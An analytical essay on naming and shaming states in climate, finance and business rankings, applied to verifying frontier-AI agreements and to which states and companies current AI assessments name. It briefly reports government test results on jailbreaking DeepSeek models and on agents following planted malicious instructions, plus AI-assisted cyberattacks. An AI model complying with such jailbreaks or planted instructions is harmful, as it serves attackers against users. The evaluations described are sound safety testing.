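Astrid Dannenberg, Marcel Lumkowsky, Emily Carlton and David Victor (2023) asked people who attend climate conferences whether naming countries would work. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that more than 800 diplomats and scientific experts replied. Of these, 77 per cent agreed with using the treaty's transparency reports to compare countries' efforts to cut emissions, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate policy.

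The respondents who expected the most from naming tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, public concern about the climate and ambitious pledges, as in much of Europe. Respondents in the United States expected less, and those in countries without strong democratic institutions, such as China, expected the least. On this view, naming is mainly useful for keeping willing governments from weakening their efforts. Victor and his colleagues consider that valuable, and point to European governments that stayed close to their climate goals after Russia cut gas supplies.

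These are opinions, and people who spend their careers in climate talks may overrate how much the talks matter. But they know their own governments, and the survey kept their countries anonymous so that they could be candid.

Respondents preferred scientists and neutral international bodies, such as the United Nations and the IPCC, to do the naming. Carlton doubts that these bodies can, because their job is to get countries to cooperate. Publicly criticising governments "is not something that these organizations do", she said. Campaign groups and journalists are better at it. The judges governments would accept are therefore the least likely to name anyone bluntly. The Paris reviews have followed this pattern so far.

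### Campaigners and climate laws

Campaign groups have criticised governments over the climate for decades, so political scientists could look for an effect on legislation. They used software to search more than two million news articles for cases in which any of 2,295 international environmental groups criticised a country over the climate. They found 12,947 cases between 1990 and 2020, covering 176 countries, and compared them with 1,352 climate laws from the same period.

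Governments that drew more criticism were more likely to pass a climate law two years later. Each increase in criticism of roughly 2.7 times raised the odds of a new law by a third. A country with a 20 per cent chance of passing a climate law in a given year, for example, would have about a 25 per cent chance after such an increase. The link held in comparisons of each country with itself over time.

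Countries responded more strongly to criticism if they depended on trade or had signed more climate agreements. A government that relies on foreign customers has more to lose from a bad reputation, and campaigners can hold a government to the treaties it has signed. Democracies responded no more strongly than other countries, although the researchers and the experts in Dannenberg's survey had expected them to. Democracies passed more climate laws anyway, so criticism may have had less left to change.

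If campaigners picked governments that were about to act anyway, criticism would seem to work even if it had no effect. The researchers checked for this and found that campaigners tended to criticise countries that traded less and had signed fewer agreements, so they were not choosing easy targets. Something else could still have caused both the criticism and the new laws, such as a domestic movement that attracted international campaigners and also pushed the law through. A new law may also be weak or badly enforced, and the researchers did not measure emissions.

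### The ranking that governments chased

The clearest case of a ranking that changed government policy is the World Bank's *Doing Business*, an annual report published from 2003 to 2019 on how easy it was to start a company, get a building permit, enforce a contract and so on. It ranked up to 190 economies, though the Bank had no authority over their business regulations.

Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2019) found in *The Power of Ranking* that governments changed their regulations in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, and some reorganised their civil services to improve their position. They combined press coverage, data on reforms, an experiment on whether rankings swayed American portfolio managers, and a case study of India. Narendra Modi's government set out to reach the top 50 and began ranking India's own states against each other. India rose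 from 142nd in the report published in 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019.

The influence of the World Bank's Doing Business report didn't depend on its accuracy. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) found almost no relation between its estimates of how long procedures took and the times that firms in the same countries reported. The two differed because the Bank measured the official rules, while firms often got things done by other means. A government could therefore climb the ranking by rewriting rules that few firms followed.

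Governments also had a reason to influence the ranking. In August 2020 the Bank suspended the report after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In September 2021 investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that, under pressure from senior managers, staff had changed China's figures for the report published in 2017. The changes put China 78th instead of 85th. When the figures were changed, the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, disputed the findings about her role. The Bank ended the report the day the findings came out. Its successor, *Business Ready*, scores countries by topic but doesn't combine the scores into an overall ranking.

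Doing Business was vulnerable because governments cared about the ranking and the institution that produced it depended on them. Without that attention, the ranking would have been safer but would have had no effect.

### Lists that move money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from other countries assess each member against these standards, and the FATF publishes a "grey list" and a "black list". Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix named weaknesses by set dates while the FATF monitors them. The FATF asks all governments to apply extra checks to countries on the black list and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. In recent years the black list has held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

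The grey list carries no formal sanction, but banks that deal with a listed country expect more risk and paperwork, and some charge more or withdraw. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joined the list. That is a very large effect, and some of it may have other causes, because countries are often listed when investors already have other reasons to worry. Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) looked at international bank flows and found no general penalty for listed countries.

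In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listing by the Financial Action Task Force significantly increased the number of countries that made financing terrorism a crime. She attributes this to banks moving money away from listed countries, which made it costly for governments to delay. Countries can also get off the list, as South Africa did in October 2025 after joining the grey list in February 2023 with 22 items to fix.

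The FATF has been more cautious with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on disclosing who really owns companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. Members suspended Russia in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. Politics also affects how the FATF treats less powerful countries. When the United States proposed grey-listing Pakistan in 2018, China, Turkey and the Gulf states at first resisted.

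The costs also fall on people who had no part in the failure, such as migrants sending money home through banks that have raised their charges. A campaign group that criticises a government does much less harm to the country's citizens, but it usually achieves less.

### Peer pressure under Paris

No bank moves money because a country has missed its climate pledge, so the Paris Agreement relies on reputation alone. The law professor Noah Sachs thinks this is not enough. In *The Paris Agreement in the 2020s* (2019), he argues against the "peer pressure proposition", the belief that governments will raise their pledges over time because others are watching.

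His main reason is that governments weigh their reputation abroad against interests at home, and usually put the interests at home first. Coal, oil and palm oil companies have influence in several of the largest emitters. A pledge is not legally binding, so breaking it does limited damage to a country's reputation, and less still if a previous government made the pledge. A government can also avoid that damage by pledging little and telling the world that "this is all we can do". Russia, the fourth-largest emitter, had a 2030 target so weak that it had already met it.

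Defenders of peer pressure reply that more than 180 countries made pledges in Paris without being obliged to. Sachs answers that these early, voluntary pledges are weak evidence that countries will accept the much steeper cuts that come later.

Tingley and Tomz's results count partly against Sachs, because foreign criticism lowered approval of a government that broke a voluntary pledge. But the experiments measured public opinion, and Sachs is mostly concerned with industries that can block policies the public supports. His point about weak pledges still holds, and Del Ponte and colleagues' players behaved much as he would predict.

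Sachs thought the treaty could plausibly break up during the 2020s, with members leaving, or break down, surviving with little effect on emissions. He didn't rule out that it would work as intended. Only the United States has left, and the pledges for 2035 are far too small, so the outcome so far is closer to a breakdown. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025) reach a similar but milder conclusion. They describe the treaty's reliance on transparency and soft peer pressure as a deliberate trade-off that made it robust, "but often at the expense of effectiveness".

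### When naming works

Naming seems to work best when a government has fallen short of a standard it had already accepted. American survey respondents punished a broken promise but mostly ignored the complaint that a kept promise was too small. Morse's evidence of changed laws comes from the FATF, whose assessors compare countries with published standards. When critics have to argue about the standard as well as the conduct, the government can easily respond by disputing the standard.

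For naming to change what a country does, someone its government needs must also care about the finding. Investors and banks cared in the two cases with the strongest effects, and campaigners had more success with countries that relied on trade. When only reputation was at stake, as in the laboratory games, peers' judgements changed promises more than conduct, or changed neither. Very large countries are harder to influence this way because few of their partners are in a position to withdraw.

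For naming to work, the government must also be willing and able to change. Naming had the most effect on American opinion when the government had already done something, and the climate experts expected it to work mainly on governments that were trying. It is much less likely to work on a government that has decided not to act, especially one that can use foreign criticism to rally its supporters. Even a willing government needs a specific way to clear its name, like South Africa's 22 items, and the money and staff to carry it out.

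The reviewers must also prevent two kinds of evasion. If they judge only whether governments keep their promises, governments can promise less, unless the treaty sets the targets, as the Montreal Protocol does. If they depend on the governments they judge, those governments can press them to change the results, as the World Bank's managers pressed their staff on China's behalf.

All of this evidence comes from climate policy, human rights, business regulation and banking, where reviewers could mostly work from public records or figures that governments had agreed to report. None of the studies tested what happens when a review names a state for how it governs AI.

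## Can a collective finding hide anyone when few states host frontier AI?

Whether a finding names states matters only if readers can't work out the names. An emissions total in the Paris stocktake covers nearly 200 parties, and the largest emitter accounts for less than a third of it. Few states host frontier AI, and one hosts far more of it than the others, so readers can infer a good deal about each state from a total.

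### Two countries with most of the computing power

*Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the computing power in those chips has gone to the United States. About 10 per cent has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

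The American share of each year's new compute was 60 to 63 per cent between 2022 and 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that it rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they are slower on average.

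The two countries are closer in the models they produce. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, counts 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones. The United Nations University's summary of the same index gives 50 and 30, so the exact counts are doubtful, but the ratio is about the same. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

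Neither measure captures frontier development exactly. Many notable models are not at the frontier, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that most chips are used for other work. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, comes closer. It shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

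Greenhouse gas emissions are spread much more widely than frontier AI. China emits about 30 per cent of the world total, the United States 11 or 12 per cent, depending on the inventory, and India about 8.

| What is measured | Largest state | Second state | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI compute since 2022 | United States, 72% | China, about 10% | about 18% |
| Compute in large AI clusters, May 2025 | United States, about 75% | China, 15% | about 10% |
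| Greenhouse gas emissions | China, about 30% | United States, about 12% | about 58% |

The middle row comes from an older estimate by Epoch AI, which covers clusters of AI chips and not all chips sold.

### What a total gives away

Suppose two states, X and Y, agree to limit the compute they use to train their largest models, and inspectors publish only the total. If X used 7 units and Y used 11, the inspectors publish 18. X can subtract its own 7 to learn that Y used 11, and Y can learn X's figure the same way. The total therefore hides each state's figure from everyone except the other state.

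With only two hosts, a collective verdict can expose a violator to the other host even if the inspectors publish it without a number, as the Paris parties did when they said that they were not collectively on track. If each host has a limit of 5 and the verdict is that they exceeded their joint limit of 10, a host that kept to its own limit knows that the other broke its limit.

The Paris total doesn't have this problem because countries already publish their emissions. AI developers publish less. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems.

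If the United States and China published an accurate joint total of their compute, each government could subtract its own and learn the other's actual figure, which outsiders can now estimate only roughly. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes two separate attempts to estimate China's compute. Both came to the equivalent of about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard unit for comparing AI hardware, but the newsletter describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

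A third host gives some protection. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have a limit of 5 and that the published total is 18, which is 3 over their combined limit of 15. X used 5, so it knows that Y and Z together used 13, but it can't tell whether Y, Z or both went over.

Suppose Y exceeded its limit and X and Z kept to theirs. X and Z will suspect each other as well as Y. Y, however, knows that the other two used 10 units between them, which is what they would have used if both had complied. The offender therefore learns more from the collective finding than X and Z do.

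A total can also miss a breach. If Y used 8, X used 5 and Z used only 2, the total is 15 and the group appears to have complied, because Z's unused allowance offsets Y's excess. This doesn't matter much in the Paris Agreement, because the temperature goal concerns total emissions and a tonne saved in one country offsets a tonne emitted in another. It would matter in an AI agreement that limited each host because one dangerous system anywhere could cause harm.

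The protection also weakens as hosts learn more. If X's intelligence services find out that Z used 5, X can work out Y's 8 from the published total. Successive totals can reveal a figure too. If Z joins the agreement late and the total rises from 13 to 18 while X's and Y's figures stay the same, Z's figure must be 5.

### The test that statistical offices use

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish business figures. If a region has only two mining companies, each can subtract its own turnover from the regional total and learn the other's. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) explains how to prevent this. The online version of its chapter on totals, sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, gives three contributors as the usual minimum for publishing a total.

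Three may be too few if one contributor is much larger than the others, since the total is then close to that contributor's own figure. The handbook therefore recommends the p-per-cent rule. Linehan and Dineen, in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, also list it in their guidance for Ireland's statistical office. The rule uses the total, X, the largest contribution, x₁, and the second largest, x₂. The total is unsafe to publish if

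X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

In words, the total is unsafe if what remains after the two largest contributions is less than p per cent of the largest.

The rule follows from subtraction. The second-largest contributor is in the best position to estimate the largest contribution, because it can subtract its own figure from the total. The estimate is too high by exactly what the smaller contributors supplied, so it is nearly right if they supplied very little.

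If the contributions are 75, 15 and 10 and p is 15, the second-largest contributor can subtract its own 15 from the total of 100 and estimate the largest at 85. The error of 10 is less than 15 per cent of the true 75, which is 11.25, so the total is unsafe. If the contributions are instead 30, 12 and many small ones that add up to 58, the same method gives an estimate of 88, nearly three times the true 30, so the total is safe.

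These two examples correspond to the shares of AI clusters in May 2025 and to greenhouse gas emissions. The newer estimates of AI compute give a closer result.

| Shares | Left after the two largest | 15% of the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clusters, May 2025: 75, 15, 10 | 10 | 11.25 | Unsafe |
| New AI compute since 2022: 72, 10, 18 | 18 | 10.8 | Safe |
| New AI compute, first half of 2026: 78, 10, 12 | 12 | 11.7 | Just safe |
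| Greenhouse gas emissions: 30, 12, 58 | 58 | 4.5 | Safe |

The third row assumes that China's share was 10 per cent in those six months, as it was over the whole period. If it was 11 per cent, the total would be unsafe. All four totals are safe if p is 10, but only the emissions total is safe if p is 30. Statistical offices choose p according to how sensitive they think the figures are, and governments would probably consider military or commercial uses of AI very sensitive.

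A total that covered only the training of frontier models would almost certainly fail. The United States and China do nearly all of it, so very little remains after subtracting the two largest contributions. If the shares were 60, 38 and 2, for example, the total would be unsafe even with p at 5. Admitting 150 countries that train no frontier models wouldn't help, because each would contribute zero.

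A published total exposes the largest host to the second largest much more than the reverse. With shares of 72 per cent for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for other states, China can subtract its own share and estimate the American one at 90, which is 25 per cent too high. The United States can subtract its share and estimate China's at 28, almost three times the true figure. The United States could improve its estimate by pooling figures with its allies. If they held 12 of the other states' 18 points, the estimate would fall to 16.

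The handbook has a stricter version of the rule for contributors who already know something about one another. If the second-largest contributor can estimate the small contributions to within q per cent, the total is unsafe when those contributions add up to less than p/q of the largest. Suppose China could estimate the compute outside the two countries to within 50 per cent. With p at 15, the threshold is 15/50 of the largest contribution, 72, or 21.6. The other countries hold 18, so a total that passed the simple test now fails. That accuracy is not hard to reach, since Epoch makes its estimates from trade records that governments can also use.

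An AI agreement would also have trouble following the handbook's advice to keep p secret. If China knew that inspectors published a total only when the total passed the test with p at 15, it could lower its upper limit for the American figure from 90 to about 78, closer to the true figure of 72. A statistical office can choose p without telling the companies it surveys, but the parties to a treaty would probably negotiate the rule themselves.

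When a total would reveal an individual contributor's figure, statistical offices can withhold it or alter the figures slightly. Inspectors could likewise publish a range, such as 15 to 20 units. With three hosts, a host that subtracted its own use from the total would then get a less precise figure for the other two. With two hosts, one that had kept to its limit of 5 would still know that the other had used at least 10.

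### Anonymous histograms

The NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, proposed a way for the Paris stocktake to show more than a total without naming any country. Its submission to the first stocktake, *Performance distributions to assess collective progress in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*, suggested publishing histograms that each group countries by their performance on one measure, such as the yearly change in their emissions, and show how many countries are in each group.

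According to NewClimate Institute, emissions were still above their 2005 level in 139 countries, but had fallen over the previous five years in 54. The institute put the fastest cuts at about 5 per cent a year and the fastest increases at almost 10 per cent. Umweltbundesamt's *Collective progress in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*, an infographic that uses another dataset, counts 42 countries with falling emissions and 138 with rising ones.

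As NewClimate Institute's *Performance Distribution Tool* explains, a global total can't show any of this because a few large emitters dominate it. The histogram has the opposite weakness because it counts every country once, giving Luxembourg the same weight as India.

The institute did not expect the histogram to keep countries fully anonymous. It wanted campaigners and journalists to use public emissions data to find their own country, compare it with the others and press their government to do better. The official document would still not single out any country, so a government could accept it under the Katowice rule.

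With three AI hosts, a histogram would reveal more to rivals than a total does. Suppose X and Z each used 5 units, which is the limit, and Y used 8. From the total alone, X couldn't tell whether one or both of the others had broken the limit. The histogram shows two hosts at 5 units and one at 8, so X can tell that only one did, and by how much. Y can be certain that both of its rivals complied.

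Readers may also be able to tell which state each bar represents. If a histogram of compute had bars at 72, 10 and 5, anyone who followed the industry would know that the first was the United States. Measures that don't depend on size would hide identities better. For example, inspectors could publish the share of required safety tests that each host had completed, and outsiders would have no obvious way to match hosts to bars. With only two hosts, though, each would recognise its own bar and know the other belonged to its rival.

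If the underlying data were secret, citizens could only guess which bar was their country's, but rival governments could work out much of the rest from their own figures.

### Which state does a model belong to?

In practice, several states may have a claim to the same compute. Oracle, an American company, has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, a Chinese company, for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials objected, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

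If Tencent had trained a frontier model on Oracle's chips in Batam, a finding based on territory would have named Indonesia, one based on chip ownership would have named the United States, and one based on the developer's headquarters would have named China. The model's users might all have been in other countries.

Companies often use compute located in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, since many customers work remotely. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad, and about a third of the compute they could use to train their most advanced models. Most of the overseas capacity Epoch has linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor, Malaysia.

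A country's AI compute can appear several times larger depending on which chips are counted. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Stanford HAI put the world total at that time at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the Chinese companies owned roughly 0.9 million. ChinaTalk's estimate is about three times as high, at 2.8 million, and includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The estimates come from different researchers and both are uncertain, but most of the difference is due to what they count.

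The choice could also determine whether a total is safe to publish. The total for the first half of 2026 narrowly passed the test, with shares of 78 per cent for the United States, 10 for China and 12 for the other countries. If China rents a fifth of its compute abroad, and none of it is in the United States, China's share by use is 12.5 per cent and the other countries' share falls to 9.5. That is below the 11.7 needed to pass, so the same total would be unsafe to publish.

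Governments and researchers have used different rules to link AI companies and models to countries. The American export rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. It counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the company is based. But as ChinaTalk notes, the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. Poleg divides a model's training compute equally among the countries associated with it, which avoids counting it twice but may assign a share to a country that had little control over the project.

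Climate negotiators settled a similar question by counting emissions where they occur. A factory in Vietnam adds to Vietnam's total even if a Korean company owns it and Europeans buy its products. Critics have long complained that this lets rich countries move their emissions abroad, though relocating a factory is expensive. An AI developer can move a training run much more easily by renting chips in another country. If an AI agreement counted only by territory, a developer could shift its work to Malaysia, and Malaysia would get the criticism.

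Counting by the country where the developer's ultimate parent company is based is harder to evade and identifies the government with the most authority over the people who design the model. That government may be unable to inspect the data centre, which only the state where it is located can easily do. A finding that names states could mention both, for example by reporting that a Chinese company had trained a model in Malaysia and that neither government had inspected the site. Naming the users' countries would reveal little about who developed the model, and for a popular system would mean naming most of the world.

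A total avoids part of this argument, because a chip in Johor counts once whichever state answers for it. But the hosts still have to agree on who reports it. If Malaysia and China each expect the other to report the chip, the total omits it, and if both report it, the total counts it twice. Subtraction then gives the wrong answer, and a host might accuse a rival of a breach when the two had only counted differently.

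## Whom do today's AI assessments name?

No international agreement yet limits frontier AI, so no reviewer has had to decide whether to name a host state for breaking one. But several bodies already publish assessments of AI and have to decide whether to name states, companies and models. Governments control the wording of some of these assessments and have no say over others. If governments tend to remove names, as they removed figures from the IPCC's 2014 summary, the assessments they control should name the fewest.

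### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the most capable AI systems and their risks. The British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching it, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute. The institute cites climate change as evidence that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action.

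Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report does not need governments' approval. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out in February, and its writers had "full discretion" over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave "technical feedback only". The countries listed include China but not the United States. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, the advisers also share and promote the findings in their own countries. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft, and the writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate.

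The assessment names companies and models freely when it describes what AI can do. It lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 as examples of leading types of system. It also credits Google's Big Sleep agent with finding a serious flaw in widely used database software.

They are vaguer about harm. Bengio and colleagues write that in November 2025 "one AI developer" reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. The developer was Anthropic, which had publicly blamed a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, but the passage names neither Anthropic nor China. The same chapter describes groups linked to "nation-states" using AI to improve their hacking, but doesn't name the states. One table, however, quotes a report that an attacker had relied on Claude to write malware.

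Other findings are counts. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These findings are anonymous distributions on the scale of specificity introduced earlier.

No government could have removed the missing names, so the writers must have left them out for other reasons. Blaming a state for a cyberattack is contentious, and a reader can understand what the AI system did without knowing who was behind it. The writers may also have wanted to keep the nominating governments, including China, involved in the next edition, though this is a guess.

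### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, and governments don't control what the panel writes. The panel's first report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

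The panel's mandate is to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, so it can tell governments what the evidence shows about a choice but not what to choose. At Katowice, the Paris parties adopted a similar rule for the stocktake, alongside a separate rule against focusing on individual parties. The UN panel has no such second rule, so it may report that the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but it may not advise the United States to share it. The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, which excludes a host state's military uses of AI.

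The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, three months after its first meeting. Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that the report was meant to inform, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. Governments did not negotiate the report's wording.

The panel named the two largest hosts, the United States and China, and gave their shares of notable models and of computing power. It said all other countries together produced only 13 notable models in 2025. In a passage on models that anyone can download, it listed Falcon from the United Arab Emirates and GigaChat and YandexGPT from Russia. It also named Anthropic's Mythos as a model that had brought recent advances in hacking ability to a critical point.

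Journalists noticed the facts that named countries. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters story in The Standard, picked out nine details from the launch, including the American and Chinese shares of computing power. The United States and China are the only countries that appear in those details.

The panel's description of the AI chip supply chain looks more diplomatic. It placed Nvidia "in the United States", ASML "in Europe" and TSMC "in East Asia". TSMC is Taiwanese, and the UN does not treat Taiwan as a state. The panel also gave a region for ASML, which is Dutch, so it may have preferred regions, but the wording also avoided an argument with China.

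The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was much vaguer about harms. Its passage on elections described robocalls that used a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" to urge people not to vote in a primary. The head of state was President Biden, and the primary was New Hampshire's in January 2024. In another case, a platform reportedly showed test accounts far more content supporting one presidential candidate than supporting a rival, and a court annulled the election. A footnote identifies the court as Romania's, but the panel didn't name the platform, TikTok, which disputed the findings. The panel also recounted the death of a 14-year-old boy who had confided in a chatbot, drawing on his mother's testimony to the US Congress, but didn't name the company, Character.AI.

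The United States and Romania were victims in the election cases, so naming them would not have accused either government of anything, and government pressure probably doesn't explain why the panel left them out. The panel may have worried about lawsuits, since courts were still dealing with the Romanian dispute and several chatbot cases, or it may have wanted readers to see a general pattern. Names would have embarrassed governments in a different passage, where the panel cited a study of 37 countries without naming any of them. The study found that language models rate countries more favourably if the state controls the media more tightly.

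Both scientific reports, then, are much more likely to name a host state or company for its capacity than for its conduct. The reports are not fully independent evidence, though, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the UN panel, two other panel members advised on the first report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, formed a network that is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. The members run joint tests, and the participating institutes agree on the wording of the results among themselves.

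Governments therefore control these texts, which name individual models. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta. In the second, which Singapore led, participants tested a model from Mistral, a French company, and one from Google in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. They reported that the models' safeguards worked differently across languages.

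However, the institutes' main aim was to find out whether laboratories in different countries would get the same results from the same test. In a third exercise, on AI agents, the participants said they were more interested in testing methods than in the models' results. Anyone could already download the Llama, Mistral and Google models, so the institutes didn't need a company's cooperation. A poor result would also mean little for any government, because nobody was comparing members' models to decide whose were safer.

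Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argues for connecting this network to the UN panel to give institutes a more global understanding of what to measure. The connection would also bring China, which has members on the panel, closer to the joint tests. The institutes might then find it harder to agree on which models to test and how to describe the results.

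### Ranking states and grading companies

Organisations outside government are much more willing to compare countries. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks 36 countries on the strength of their AI sectors, combining research, investment, skilled workers, computing infrastructure, policy and other measures into one score. In the ranking released in late 2025, the United States came first, China second and India third. Stanford decides the method and the wording, and the countries cannot veto either.

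The ranking measures AI strength, not safety. A country that trained more powerful models without testing them could rise in the table. The responsible AI part of the score counts research papers on subjects such as privacy and fairness, so it shows how much a country's researchers write about these subjects, not whether its companies are careful. The Global Health Security Index caused similar confusion when the public took its ranking of capacity as a forecast of performance.

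Governments have little reason to object to a ranking of strength if they do well in it. The Indian government publicised its third place in the Stanford tool's ranking. States would probably react differently to a ranking of how well they control the risks of frontier AI, and the Stanford tool provides no evidence about that reaction.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies on their safety practices. Its staff collect the evidence, and a group of independent experts assigns the grades. The eight companies in the December 2025 edition received the following grades.

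| Company | Home country of parent | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The institute grades so few companies that readers can easily take the table as a verdict on China and the United States. All three Chinese companies got a D or lower, while three of the five American ones did better. The grades are a poor guide to how well either government regulates AI, because they give credit for safety policies that companies publish voluntarily. The institute warned in its July 2025 edition that such self-governance is less common in China, where the state already regulates AI developers. A company that obeyed strict laws but published little could score below one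 that published a detailed policy in a country with weak laws.

The institute also avoids the previous section's problem of deciding which state a model belongs to, because it grades the company that made the model.

### Testing a rival's models

The bluntest findings in these assessments come from a government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Two months earlier, President Trump's administration had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

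CAISI compared several DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When its testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on that model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones.

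The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as a comparison of American AI and "adversary AI", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and short-sighted. Readers who trusted the measurements might still have doubted the conclusion, because the department that published the tests also promotes American exports.

There is also a fair technical objection, which is that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers, without the filters that DeepSeek applies in its own service. In an article in *Nature* that month, DeepSeek's researchers had described the safety of their R1 model as moderate by itself and better with those filters. Both accounts could be right, but the American finding is more relevant to a business that downloads the model, and DeepSeek's is more relevant to someone who uses its app.

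The evaluation's effect abroad is hard to judge. Italy, Australia, Taiwan and South Korea had all restricted DeepSeek by the end of February 2025, before the evaluation, mostly over data protection and security. China's foreign ministry responded to the earlier restrictions by accusing governments of stretching national security and politicising trade and technology, without addressing the evidence. An evaluation announced in Lutnick's terms could easily rally Chinese opinion, as American criticism on human rights sometimes has, but nobody appears to have tested this.

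In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. A second government's tests are useful because Britain, though an American ally, has less of a stake in the contest between American and Chinese companies. In China, the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed American and Chinese models together in 2025 and reported that none had crossed its red lines.

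### Do names disappear when governments control the text?

Today's AI assessments don't support a simple rule that scientists name companies and countries while governments avoid doing so. The US government had complete control over the DeepSeek evaluation, which named a Chinese company. Scientists with full discretion over their own text did not name Anthropic, TikTok or the country that Anthropic had blamed for a cyberattack.

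Whether the party that would be criticised has a say matters more. The table orders the texts by how many governments had to accept the wording. It also includes the Bletchley Declaration, a statement that governments agreed at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, because no AI assessment has been negotiated that way.

| Text | Who settles the wording | Whom it names |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ranking | A university | 36 states, ranked by strength |
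| Company safety grades | A non-profit and its experts | Eight companies, graded |
| Safety report by Bengio and colleagues | Scientists, with comments from governments' nominees | Companies and models, mostly for capabilities |
| Report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Scientists whom governments appointed | States, companies and models, mostly for capacity |
| DeepSeek evaluation | One government | A rival's company and its models, for failings |
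| Joint tests | Several governments' institutes | Models, with little judgement |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 governments and the European Union | No company or model, and states only as participants |

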